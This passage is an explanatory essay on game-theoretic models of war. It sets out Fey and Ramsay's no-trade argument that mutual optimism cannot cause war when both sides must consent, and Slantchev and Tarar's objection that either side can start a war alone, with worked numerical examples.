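# Can mutual optimism cause war when either side can start one alone?

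## What is mutual optimism, and why would anyone doubt that it causes war?

Mutual optimism is one of the most widely accepted explanations of why wars begin. When two states in a dispute each believe they would do well in a war, neither will settle for what the other is willing to give. The idea comes mainly from *The Causes of War* (1973), by the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey. Political scientists later restated it using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two of them, Fey and Ramsay (2007), then argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* that the explanation is logically inconsistent. They reasoned that two opponents cannot both be right to expect victory, and that a rational leader who sees the other side ready to fight should wonder what the other side knows. Their critics replied that this reasoning works only if a war needs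 the consent of both sides, and that either side can start one alone.

### War as a costly lottery

Both camps start from a model that *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) made standard. States A and B dispute a prize of size 1, say a stretch of territory, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the prize. A's expected payoff from war is therefore p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB.

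Those two numbers add up to 1 − cA − cB, which is less than the whole prize. In peace the two sides can divide all of it, so they can always find a division that both prefer to war. Any division that gives A more than p − cA and less than p + cB will do. These divisions make up the bargaining range, and its width, cA + cB, equals what the two sides save by not fighting.

In Fearon's example, two sides can divide $100 or fight for all of it. War costs each side $20 and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects $50 less $20, or $30. Both sides therefore prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 over war. The result assumes that states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks neither assumption is very demanding, since states can add money or other issues to the deal, and he mentions Mafia families who allotted construction contracts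 by lottery. He is puzzled that states fight at all, since both sides know beforehand that war will be costly and some bargain would spare them the cost.

Disagreement about p offers an answer. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at p, B puts its own chance at r, and the two figures add up to more than 1. Each side now holds out for more, and the range shrinks. It disappears once the excess of p + r over 1 is larger than the two costs together. In the $100 example, if both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Milder disagreements can do it too. With a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.2 to each side:

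| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | Least A will take | Least B will take | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 only |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.25 | none |

In the last row B thinks it will probably lose, and there is still no deal. As Fey and Ramsay point out, the explanation only requires the two sides' estimates to be inconsistent with each other, so it can apply even when one side thinks defeat more likely than victory.

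Optimism is mutual when each side, judging by its own private information, expects more from war than from the settlement. It therefore depends on the settlement as well as on the two sides' estimates of their chances. In the row where both sides put their chances at 0.80, each expects 0.60 from war. If the settlement is an even split, both prefer to fight, and the optimism is mutual. If the settlement gives A 0.70 and B 0.30, only B prefers to fight, and the optimism is unilateral, even though neither side's estimate has changed.

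### Blainey's version and Wittman's

Blainey studied about three centuries of wars and found that leaders were typically optimistic at the start of them. Wars usually begin, he wrote, "when two nations disagree on their relative strength". A Hoover Institution review of his book quotes his forecast that war is "highly likely" when two nations are at odds over a vital issue and both expect to win easily, and unlikely when neither is confident. He also argued that war is the most reliable test of who is stronger, so fighting lets the two sides agree again. The book reached a fourth edition in 2025, with additions on Ukraine and Gaza. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of that edition, quotes Blainey's line: "Each of the opposing leaders expected victory – a result which was obviously impossible."

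In *How a War Ends*, the economist Donald Wittman (1979) treated ending a war as a rational calculation, in which the fighting continues unless both sides believe that a settlement would make them better off. He argued that a war can start and continue because the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning need not add up to 1, since they are "based on different sources of information".

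Blainey and Wittman describe different kinds of optimism. Blainey attributed it to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", to patriotic fervour and to leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon remarked that this hardly sounds like a rationalist explanation, although the literature had treated it as one. Wittman's belligerents, by contrast, calculate. The no-trade objection is aimed at people who calculate and is much weaker against people who are deluded. Slantchev and Tarar observe in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that a leader who is convinced of his superiority, and thinks his opponent cannot see it, will learn nothing from her eagerness to fight and will want to teach her a lesson.

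So the disputed claim, which is narrower than Blainey's, is that two rational governments, each reasoning correctly from what it knows, can go to war because both expect more from war than from peace.

### What each side knows, and knows about the other

Fearon considers three reasons two governments might disagree about who would win a war: emotion, the complexity of war, and private information, meaning facts that only one side has. Examples include the quality of its troops, its battle plan and its allies' promises. On a strict definition of rationality, only private information can explain the disagreement, because, as the game theorist John Harsanyi argued, two rational people with identical information should arrive at identical probabilities. Game theorists call what a side privately knows about itself its type. For example, A knows whether it is a strong or a weak type, but B can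 only estimate the probability of each.

Harsanyi's argument also implies a common prior, meaning the odds that both sides would assign if neither had private information. This is a substantial assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) records the complaint that the main argument for it amounts to restating it. But without a common prior, the two sides could disagree simply because they started with different opinions, and neither would have anything to learn from the other.

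A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that nobody else knows. The fact is not yet common knowledge, but it becomes so when one student says it aloud. Britain and any enemy have common knowledge that Britain is an island, but not of the state of the enemy's reserves.

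Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior, and their current estimates of some event are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the outset. One person sees a toss land heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees a different toss land tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw. Both then know that there was one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

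The proof is an averaging argument. Suppose E is everything that the two people commonly know. If it is common knowledge that the first person's estimate is q, then that person would hold the estimate q after every private signal compatible with E. The average over those signals, which is the probability of the event given E, is therefore also q. The same goes for the second person's estimate. Since they share a prior, there is only one probability given E, so the two estimates are equal. The proof requires common knowledge, which is more than each person knowing the other's estimate. Aumann constructs a case in which one person stays at 1/2 and the other at 1/3 although each knows the other's estimate, because the second cannot be sure that the first knows the second's estimate.

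A strategy is a complete plan, covering what a side would do as each of its possible types. Two strategies form an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own while the other keeps to its plan. When the players hold private information and update their beliefs correctly, this is called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, each side can anticipate the other's plan without knowing the other's type, so it can learn something from what the other side does.

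### The dice game

Fey and Ramsay introduce their objection with a game of chance. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and look only at their own. They then announce at the same time whether they agree to a contest. If both agree, they compare dice. The higher roll earns +1, the lower −1, and a tie 0, and each player also pays a cost c of less than 1/6. If either refuses, there is no contest and both get 0.

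Suppose first that Alice considers only her own die. Bob's could show anything from 1 to 6. With a 4, she beats three of his rolls, ties with one and loses to two, for an average gain of 1/6, which just covers the cost. With a 3, she loses 1/6 on average. On this naive estimate, she agrees to the contest if she rolls a 4, 5 or 6 and refuses otherwise, and Bob does the same. A quarter of the time, both roll 4 or more, and the contest takes place because of mutual optimism, meaning that both expect to gain.

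But Alice's agreement has no effect unless Bob agrees too, and he agrees only with certain rolls. She should therefore consider how she would fare against those rolls. The table gives her average winnings, before the cost, for each plan she might expect Bob to follow.

| Rolls on which Bob agrees | Alice holds a 4 | Alice holds a 5 | Alice holds a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any roll | +1/6 | +1/2 | +5/6 |
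| 4, 5 or 6 | −2/3 | 0 | +2/3 |
| 5 or 6 | −1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| 6 only | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Even a naive Bob refuses with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, he has rolled at least a 4. Alice can then at best tie with a 4, so she refuses with it, and Bob refuses with a 4 by the same reasoning. Each now agrees only with a 5 or a 6. Against such an opponent a 5 ties or loses, so both refuse with a 5 as well. (The table shows that a 5 was already a bad bet one step earlier, since it only broke even before the cost.) Each now agrees only with a 6. But if both have a 6, they are certain to tie, and each bears the cost c and gains nothing. So Alice refuses even with a 6, which cannot lose and which she would naively have valued at 5/6 less the cost. There is no equilibrium in which the contest takes place.

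Alice's second way of thinking is a strategic inference, in which she revises her naive estimate by asking what Bob must know for her choice to make a difference. Bob's willingness to play lowers her estimate of her chances, however good her die is.

### The no-trade theorem

Economists had met the same problem in financial markets. Suppose grain traders have already made every exchange worth making for ordinary reasons, such as insurance, and then receive private information, such as a report on the crop halfway through the growing season. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that if the traders are rational and it is common knowledge that all of them are willing to make some further trade, none of them can expect to gain from it. If they are also strictly averse to risk, they will not trade at all. The only motive left is the hope of a favourable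 bet, and the others' willingness to take the opposite side is evidence that the bet is not favourable. A colleague named this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member. The theorem requires slightly less than a common prior, since the traders may start with different opinions about the crop as long as they agree on what any given report would mean.

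People can easily underestimate how much reasoning this takes. In an example from Milgrom and Stokey, two traders bet a dollar on which of two outcomes will occur, the first on outcome 1 and the second on outcome 2. A signal with five possible values is related to the outcome as follows.

| Signal | Probability together with outcome 1 | Probability together with outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
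| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first trader cannot tell signal 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and the second cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. If the signal is 3, the first trader knows only that it is 3 or 4 and gives outcome 1 a 2/3 chance. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3 and gives outcome 2 a 2/3 chance. Each expects to win, although anyone who knew the signal would give the two outcomes even odds.

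A trader who thinks only one step ahead still takes the bet. The first trader, unable to tell signal 3 from signal 4, sees that a naive opponent would accept at either, so the opponent's acceptance seems uninformative. It becomes informative only after more steps of reasoning. At signal 5 the first trader knows the signal exactly and refuses, because outcome 2 is four times as likely. The second trader, who can't tell 4 from 5, can therefore infer that an accepted bet means signal 4, where outcome 2 has a chance of only 1/4, and also refuses. The first trader then knows that the bet can go through only at signal 3, where the odds are even, so even slight risk aversion would make the trader refuse.

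### From dice to armies

Fey and Ramsay replace Alice and Bob with two countries, East and West, and the die with a secret report on the quality of troops or the reliability of allies. When both reports are good, each country may naively expect more from war than from peace. Yet if war comes only when both choose to stand and fight, each should treat the other's choice to fight as Alice treats Bob's yes. Fey and Ramsay also prove a general theorem for games in which both sides must agree to fight. The suspicion was older than their work. Fearon noted in 1995 that a 1989 book by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose had applied Aumann's result to the question of who would win a war.

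The argument depends on the rule that either player can call the contest off. Blainey made a similar claim about war, which he said could begin only "with the consent of at least two nations". The Hoover Institution's reviewer admired nearly everything else in his book but found that part unpersuasive. Slantchev and Tarar reject the rule because, they argue, a state cannot impose peace on an opponent who strictly prefers war. A trader who dislikes the terms can prevent the trade by walking away, but a government that declines to fight may still be invaded.

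Suppose instead that either Alice or Bob can force the contest, whatever the other answers. If Alice holds a 6, she no longer needs Bob's agreement, so the unravelling can't begin as it did before, with what his agreement would reveal about his die. Does optimism on both sides then lead to a fight after all, or should Alice learn from something else in Bob's behaviour?

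## How does the no-trade argument rule out war when both sides must agree to fight?

The dice game is one example with convenient numbers. Fey and Ramsay prove the same result for every game in which war needs the consent of both sides, regardless of how many actions the game offers or what each side privately knows. The proof is only a few lines long, but it relies on a precise definition of what it means for a country to know something.

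### What a country knows

A state of the world is a complete description of one way things might be, including the quality of both armies, their plans and the promises of their allies. Suppose there are five possible states, numbered 1 to 5. An event is any set of states. For example, the event "B has reliable allies" is the set of all states in which country B has reliable allies.

Private information lets a country tell some states of the world apart but not others. In Fey and Ramsay's example, a country's information sorts five states into two groups, {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5}, and the country cannot tell apart the states within each group. These groups make up its information partition. If the true state is 1, the country knows only that it is 1 or 3. It knows that the event {1, 2, 3} has occurred, because both of the states it considers possible belong to that event. The event {1, 2} has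 also occurred, but the country does not know this, because the state might be 3.

The country is fully rational because the groups in its partition never overlap. With overlapping groups, a leader might always consider possible the true state and its immediate neighbours, so that in state 2 she thinks it could be 1, 2 or 3. But in state 1 she would have ruled out state 3, and in state 3 she would still consider state 4 possible. Since she considers 3 possible but not 4, she can deduce that the state is 2. Only a partition leaves nothing further to deduce in this way.

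An event is self-evident to a country if the country knows it has occurred whenever it occurs. For the country with groups {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5}, the event {1, 3} is self-evident. The event {1, 2, 3} is not, because in state 2 the country thinks the state might be 4 or 5. Fey and Ramsay call an event public if it is self-evident to both countries. A public event is common knowledge whenever it occurs.

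Suppose country A has that partition, while country B can also tell state 2 from states 4 and 5, perhaps because B alone knows whether a certain ally will help it. All five states are equally likely, the settlement splits a prize of size 1 evenly, and war lowers each country's payoff by 0.05.

| State | States A considers possible | States B considers possible | A's true chance of winning | A's naive estimate of its chance | B's naive estimate of its chance |
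|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Mutual optimism exists in state 2, where A expects 0.55 from war and B expects 0.65, while the settlement gives each of them 0.50. A is right about its odds, since it wins 60% of the time on average across states 2, 4 and 5. But B is willing to fight only in state 2, where A's chance of winning is 0.30. If war needs both countries' consent, A's consent can lead to war only in state 2, where war is worth 0.25 to A, so A settles.

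### The assumptions

Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers every game that meets the following conditions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior | Without private information, both countries would give each state the same probability | Leaders who simply start from different opinions |
| Costly war | Fighting costs each country something in every state | A government that profits from the fighting itself |
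| Efficient settlement | The two shares add up to the whole prize | Negotiations as wasteful as war |
| War as a mutual act | Each country has an action that brings about the settlement even if the other stands firm | The invasion of a country that is willing to settle |
| Settlement terms independent of conduct | The shares may depend on the state of the world, but not on who chose to settle | Concessions won by outlasting the opponent |
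| War prospects independent of conduct | A country's chance of winning does not depend on how the war began | An advantage from surprise attack |
| War as a public event | Whenever war occurs, both countries know it | A country that goes to war without realising it |

Some of these assumptions are weaker than they look. Bargaining can be costly, for instance, as long as it costs less than war, because the model's cost of war can then be defined as the difference between the two costs. The settlement can also represent the result of almost any negotiation. In an equilibrium of a bargaining game, each country's private information determines its actions, and the two countries' actions determine how they divide the prize. The outcome is therefore a rule that assigns a division to each state of the world, and the theorem allows any such rule.

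### The proof

Suppose the two countries' plans form an equilibrium, and let W be the set of states of the world in which those plans lead to war. Fey and Ramsay assume that W contains at least one state and derive a contradiction.

In every state in W, each country must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement, which means that its estimated chance of winning must be at least as large as its expected share of the settlement plus its expected cost of fighting. If this were false for A in some state, A could do better by choosing the settlement, and its plan would not belong to an equilibrium. This step relies on each side's power to choose the settlement. If A could not stop the war, it might have to fight a war it did not want, and the inequality would not follow.

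The next step is to average over W. Because war is public, A never confuses a state in which war occurs with one in which it does not, so W consists of whole groups from A's partition. A prefers war in each of those groups, and therefore also on average over all of them. In a later paper, Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, call this the Sure Thing Principle. If someone would take a bet whatever they were about to learn, they should be willing to take it before learning anything. Write p for a country's chance of winning, s for its share of the settlement and c for its cost of war, and let E[ · | W] stand for the average over the states in W, weighted by their prior probabilities. Then

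E[pA | W] ≥ E[sA | W] + E[cA | W].

The same reasoning applies to B:

E[pB | W] ≥ E[sB | W] + E[cB | W].

The common prior ensures that both averages use the same weights, so the two inequalities can be added. In every state the two chances of winning sum to 1, and so do the two shares. What remains is

1 ≥ 1 + E[cA + cB | W].

War could occur in equilibrium only if its average total cost were zero or less. Both sides' costs are positive in every state, so no such equilibrium exists.

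In the five-state example, the two countries would fight throughout states 2, 4 and 5 only if A's chance of winning averaged at least 0.55 over those states. But B would fight in state 2 only if A's chance there were 0.45 or less, and in states 4 and 5 only if A's chance averaged 0.45 or less over those two. A's average over all three states would then be at most 0.45, so no change to the winning chances in the table could satisfy both countries.

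Mutual optimism can still arise, as it does in state 2, but the theorem rules out both countries agreeing to fight because of it. This holds for any costs of war above zero.

Fey and Ramsay say that their result holds whether the two countries decide in turn or at the same moment. When they decide at the same moment, as Alice and Bob did, neither yet knows whether there will be a war, so war is not public when they choose. A small change to the averaging shows why the result still holds. If B is going to settle, A's choice makes no difference, because the settlement follows on the same terms either way. A should therefore consider only the states in which B stands firm. It must prefer war on average over those states, and the two inequalities then add up as before.

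Wittman's version of mutual optimism is the special case in which the settlement divides the prize the same way in every state. The theorem rules out war in that case for any division, even one that gives B a hundredth of the prize. B would usually prefer to fight for more, but A would gladly accept that settlement and has the power to choose it.

### Leaders who ignore bad news

Real leaders do not reason this carefully, and Fey and Ramsay ask how careless leaders can be before the result no longer holds. They draw on the political psychologists Robert Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who described leaders too busy to absorb what they are told and leaders unwilling to accept what they do not want to hear.

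Suppose an adviser tells a leader when her ally is ready to fight and otherwise says nothing. A rational leader would infer from silence that the ally is not ready, but an inattentive leader would infer nothing. The inattentive leader considers only the true state possible when the ally is ready, but considers both states possible when it is not. Fey and Ramsay call such information nested, meaning that of any two overlapping sets of states she might consider possible, one contains the other. They also require her to be nondeluded, which means that she never rules out the true state.

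Suppose the two states are equally likely, and she wins when the ally is ready and loses when it is not. She estimates her chance of winning as 1 when the ally is ready and 1/2 when it is not. These estimates average 3/4, although she wins only half the time. She is overconfident, but there is still no war by mutual optimism. For war to occur in both states, she must prefer fighting even when the adviser is silent, and her estimate is then 1/2, the correct average for the two states. The general proof likewise keeps only the largest of the overlapping sets. These do not overlap, they cover every state in which war occurs, and the leader prefers war at each of them, so the averaging works as before.

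This result is limited because it still requires war to be a public event. In an example where the enemy knows whether the ally is ready, the settlement gives the leader 0.30, and war costs each side 0.05, the enemy will fight only if the ally is not ready. A leader who hears nothing expects 0.45 from war, so she will fight too, unless she realises that the enemy's willingness to fight means the ally is not ready. The theorem does not cover a leader who misses this, because war would occur only when the ally was not ready, and for war to be public she would have to know that. The theorem therefore allows leaders to overlook bad news from their advisers, but it requires them to recognise the bad news in their opponent's decision to fight, which is the argument's central inference.

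Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, studies a closely related mistake, in which a country overlooks that a richer rival has more to lose but is also harder to beat. In the simplest case, each of two countries is rich or poor with equal probability, and the winner of a war takes everything both own, less the cost of fighting. Suppose a rich country has 100 and a poor one has nothing, the winner pays a cost of 5, and a rich country beats a poor one 90% of the time and another rich one half the time. On average, a rich country wins 70% of its wars, and the prize is 145. If it multiplies these two figures, it expects 101.5 from war, which is more than the 100 it would keep in peace. If it accounts for rich rivals being harder to beat, it expects only 91.5. Two rich countries that both make this mistake will both prefer war, although each is correct about its average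 chance of winning and the average prize.

Fey and Ramsay show that their two conditions cannot be weakened. If a leader can rule out the true state, the result fails because a country that is certain to lose may be convinced that it will win. To show that the result can also fail without nesting, they give an example with four states, in which B cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart and both sides know when the state is 4.

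| State | Prior probability | Winner | States A considers possible | A's estimate of its chance | With nesting restored | A's estimate then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | B | 1, 2 | 3/5 | 1, 2 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 3/8 | A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | B | 2, 3 | 3/5 | 1, 2, 3 | 3/7 |
| 4 | 1/8 | A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Across states 1, 2 and 3, A wins with probability 3/7. But A never estimates its chance at less than 3/5, because in states 1 and 3, where it would lose, it still thinks it might be in state 2, where it would win. B correctly estimates its own chance at 4/7. If the settlement is an even split and war costs each side 0.05, A expects at least 0.55 from war and B expects about 0.52, so both fight in all three states. B fights only if A's share of the settlement is at least 3/7 plus the cost. (The published appendix mistakenly gives 4/7 plus the cost, which understates the range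 of settlements for which war is possible.) When nesting is restored, A's estimate in state 3 falls to 3/7. A then fights in that state only if its share is at most 3/7 minus the cost, so no settlement makes both countries willing to fight there.

Differing priors can also produce a war. If A and B have no private information but each starts out believing that it has a 70% chance of winning, both will prefer war to an even split if the losses from fighting are small. The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam had based a model of war on this kind of disagreement. Fey and Ramsay prove that differing priors are mathematically equivalent to faulty reasoning. For any game between players who share a prior but process information badly, there is a game between fully rational players with different priors in which each action has the same expected payoff as in the original, so the same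 choices are best, and vice versa. A in the four-state example behaves exactly like a rational country that initially overestimated its chances.

The conditions on faulty reasoning therefore translate into limits on how far two priors can differ before war becomes possible. Fey and Ramsay regard the choice between the two descriptions as largely a matter of taste, but prefer to speak of faulty reasoning because it explains where the disagreement comes from. The equivalence also weakens their conclusion, because anyone who believes that governments bring different prior opinions to a crisis, as the moods and patriotic fervour that Blainey describes would suggest, can accept the theorem and still think that mutual optimism causes wars.

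### Why assume mutual consent?

Fey and Ramsay assumed that war needs mutual consent because they wanted to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war. Wars can also begin because states cannot commit to keeping an agreement, or because leaders want to stay in power, and a war in a model with several causes is poor evidence for any one of them. So they looked for games in which only mutual optimism could cause war. If either country can choose the settlement, a country that prefers it will take it, and any war that still occurs must be one that both countries prefer. The theorem shows that mutual optimism never produces war in these games, although the usual explanation implies that it should. In 2011 they called these games a "thought experiment" and said that the games were not meant as realistic models of conflict.

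They required settlement terms not to depend on what the sides do, for the same reason. In one of their examples, neither side has private information, each has an even chance of winning, and the terms depend on who stands firm. If war costs 0.10, the payoffs to A and B are as follows.

| | B stands firm | B negotiates |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | War: 0.40, 0.40 | 1, 0 |
| A negotiates | 0, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 |

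Each side gains by standing firm whatever the other does, so they fight. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both negotiated. Either side could have prevented the war, but only by giving up the whole prize. Optimism doesn't cause this war, since both sides know the odds exactly.

Fey and Ramsay also argue that war by mutual optimism loses its meaning if one country can start a war by itself. They find it "hard to understand what is mutual about mutual optimism" when only one side's expectations enter into the decision. They add that such games will always include some wars that only one side wanted, and cite a companion paper for this claim.

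In 2007, Fey and Ramsay concluded from this argument that "we should look elsewhere for our causes of war". They suggested that historians reconsider the First World War. Germany may have fought in 1914 because it expected to win, or because, as its chief of staff Moltke wrote, a coming conflict with Russia left it "no alternative but to fight a preventative war". Fey and Ramsay would favour Moltke's explanation because it is logically consistent and mutual optimism is not. But that is a reason to prefer it only if the leaders of 1914 were as rational as the theorem requires. Fey and Ramsay were more cautious in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), where they wrote that if war does not occur in a model of this kind, then optimism on both sides is at most one of several ingredients that lead to war.

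Fey and Ramsay illustrate the intuition behind the theorem with two countries that have a hot line. If it is common knowledge that the countries are about to fight, Fey and Ramsay argue, at least one of them will want to call and make a proposal that the other will accept. They contrast this with a model in which A makes a single, final demand without knowing whether B is weak or tough. A may rationally demand a lot, because a weak B would give in. If B refuses, A learns that B is tough. A would now rather settle, but the rules of the game don't allow it to make another offer. Fey and Ramsay therefore attribute this war to the rules rather than to mutual optimism.

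In state 2 of the five-state example, a call could work. Once A realises which state it is in, it expects only 0.25 from war, while B expects 0.65. A could offer B anything from 0.65 to 0.75 of the prize, and both would be at least as well off as if they fought. But the theorem does not require A to make such an offer. A can choose the even split, which leaves B with 0.50, and B cannot refuse it. Slantchev and Tarar think no state has the power to impose a settlement in this way.

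## Is it reasonable to assume that either side can impose peace?

Fey and Ramsay's critics found no mistake in the proof, but they object to the theorem's assumption that either side can impose peace by refusing to fight. Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”*, call the proof's logic "impeccable" and recall that the result startled them because it seemed to leave no room for war in the models they worked with.

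Slantchev and Tarar argue that a model of trade can sensibly let either party impose "no trade", because the other party can neither force the deal through nor demand compensation for losing it. A government can also avoid a war it does not want, but only by offering terms that its opponent finds at least as good as fighting. They use "unilateral peace" to mean the opposite assumption, that one side can impose a settlement on an opponent who would rather fight.

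### A settlement worse than war

Their main example has no private information. Each side has an even chance of winning, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1/4, so both know that war is worth 1/4 to each of them. The settlement gives A 4/5 of the prize and B 1/5. Under the rules of the 2007 theorem, the payoffs to A and B are as follows.

| | B stands firm | B negotiates |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | War: 1/4, 1/4 | 4/5, 1/5 |
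| A negotiates | 4/5, 1/5 | 4/5, 1/5 |

War is worth 1/4 to B, and the settlement is worth only 1/5. But if B stands firm, A negotiates, and B still gets 1/5. In every equilibrium, A negotiates and B accepts a settlement that it likes less than war. If A needed B's agreement, A would have to offer 1/4 and keep 3/4, which both sides prefer to fighting. Because A can impose peace alone, it avoids conceding the extra 1/20.

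Both sides in this example know everything, so the peace cannot result from one side inferring anything from the other's willingness to fight. Slantchev and Tarar suspect that the same is true when the sides have private information, and that the theorem's peace comes from A's power to impose terms.

The example makes a convincing case that the assumption is unrealistic, but it is weaker evidence that the theorem tests the wrong thing, because only B prefers war and so the optimism is not mutual. Fey and Ramsay designed their games so that war could not occur without mutual optimism, which means B must accept peace even though it prefers war.

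In a longer version of their article, Slantchev and Tarar argue that A can refuse to fight a real attacker only by meeting the attacker's demands, which amounts to surrender. If A would rather surrender the whole prize than fight for it, B can demand the whole prize from the start. The usual models leave surrender out because they assume that each side expects to gain something from war, so fighting is better than giving up everything. If either side could impose peace alone, any state could keep a favourable status quo by declining to fight those who resent it. Slantchev and Tarar remark in the appendix that the United States could then have won the second phase of the Iraq war by declining to fight the insurgents.

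Fey and Ramsay had listed dissatisfied states that want to revise the status quo as a separate cause of war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that one cannot define dissatisfaction without mentioning what a state expects from war. A state is dissatisfied if peace gives it less than it expects from fighting, so optimism is one source of dissatisfaction. That is right, but it concerns each side separately. In the example, B's expectations are enough to make B want a war, regardless of A's.

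### The hot line

Slantchev and Tarar also modeled Fey and Ramsay's hot line to see whether a caller would make a proposal that the other side would accept.

In each period A proposes a division, and B accepts or refuses it. If B refuses, A can either let the refusal stand, in which case they fight, or keep the talks open and make another proposal in the next period. The status quo stays in force while they talk. Both sides care somewhat less about later periods than about earlier ones.

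With the shares and war payoffs of the last example, suppose that each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, so that a permanent income of 1 per period is worth 10 today. The status quo is worth 8 to A and 2 to B, and a war in the first period is worth 2.5 to each. A can always secure 8 by keeping the talks open, so it does this after any refusal, and there is never a war. B never accepts less than 1/5, because it gets 1/5 by refusing. A never offers more than 1/5, because it would gain nothing by doing so. Conceding 1/4, for example, would leave A with 7.5 instead of 8.

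Only two kinds of equilibrium remain. Either B eventually accepts the status quo, or A makes insulting offers forever and B always refuses them. A's beliefs about B's strength make no difference to either. Slantchev and Tarar call the result "substantively silly" and ask whether anyone doubts that B would attack if faced with endless talks and a bad status quo.

Fey and Ramsay could answer that their theorem predicts peace and that peace is the outcome in the model. But the model refutes the story about the telephone call, because a caller who can stop the war without the other side's agreement has no reason to propose anything the other side would like.

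If B can instead hang up and attack, A's last-minute proposal has to be good enough for B to accept. Fey and Ramsay's caller makes a generous proposal because B has revealed its strength by refusing an earlier, less generous one. But if B expects a generous proposal to follow every refusal, a weak B will refuse the earlier proposal too. A then learns nothing from the refusal, remains as optimistic as before, and has no reason to be generous. A refusal is informative only if it might lead to war, because that risk deters a weak B from imitating a strong one. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that a hot line that always prevented war would also prevent A from learning whether B is strong, which A needs to know to make the right proposal.

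### Why A's beliefs drop out

The appendix uses a small game with private information that satisfies every condition of the theorem. The world is in one of two states. B knows which, and A assigns probability q to state 2. A moves first and can either negotiate, which leads to the settlement, or stand firm. If A stands firm, B chooses between the settlement and war.

To put numbers on it, suppose the settlement is an even split and war costs each side 0.10.

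| State | Probability | A's chance of winning | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | If A stands firm, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − q | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | negotiates |
| 2 | q | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | fights |

A gets 0.50 if it negotiates. If it stands firm, it gets 0.50 in state 1, where B backs down, and 0.20 in state 2. Standing firm therefore lowers A's average payoff by 0.30 × q, where q is the probability of state 2, so A negotiates however unlikely state 2 is.

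The general argument has the same form. Write r₁ and r₂ for A's share of the settlement in the two states, and w₂ for what A expects from war in state 2. Negotiating gives A

(1 − q)r₁ + q r₂,

and standing firm gives it

(1 − q)r₁ + q w₂.

The first terms are identical, so A only has to compare r₂ with w₂. The settlement must be better for A, because B fights in state 2 only if war gives B at least its share of the settlement. Since war also destroys part of the prize, A would be left with less than its own share. The value of q affects how much A would lose by standing firm, but not which choice is better.

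Slantchev and Tarar infer that the theorem cannot be used to judge mutual optimism, because mutual optimism explains war by beliefs and the theorem's result does not depend on beliefs. This inference is mistaken in one respect. The terms that cancel are those for the state in which B would not fight, and ignoring that state is what Fey and Ramsay mean by a strategic inference. For the same reason, Alice ignores the rolls on which Bob refuses.

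Suppose we change state 1 so that A's chance of winning there is 0.90 and war would be worth 0.80 to it. If q is 0.10, A's naive expectation from war is 0.74, well above the 0.50 it gets from the settlement. In state 2, B also expects more from war than from the settlement, so the optimism is mutual. A nevertheless negotiates. Its optimism rests on the war worth 0.80, which cannot happen because B would never fight it. The theorem was supposed to establish that such optimism has no effect on A's choice.

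Slantchev and Tarar are right, however, that the cancellation depends on the rules. A must be able to get the settlement whenever it wants, and must get the same share in state 1 whether it negotiates or waits for B to negotiate.

### A small reward for standing firm

The appendix therefore changes the second of these rules slightly. In the original state 1, where each side has an even chance, A's share rises by a small amount e, for example 0.05, if A stands firm and B backs down. A then gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45, which B still prefers to the 0.40 it expects from war. Nothing changes in state 2, and either side can still choose peace.

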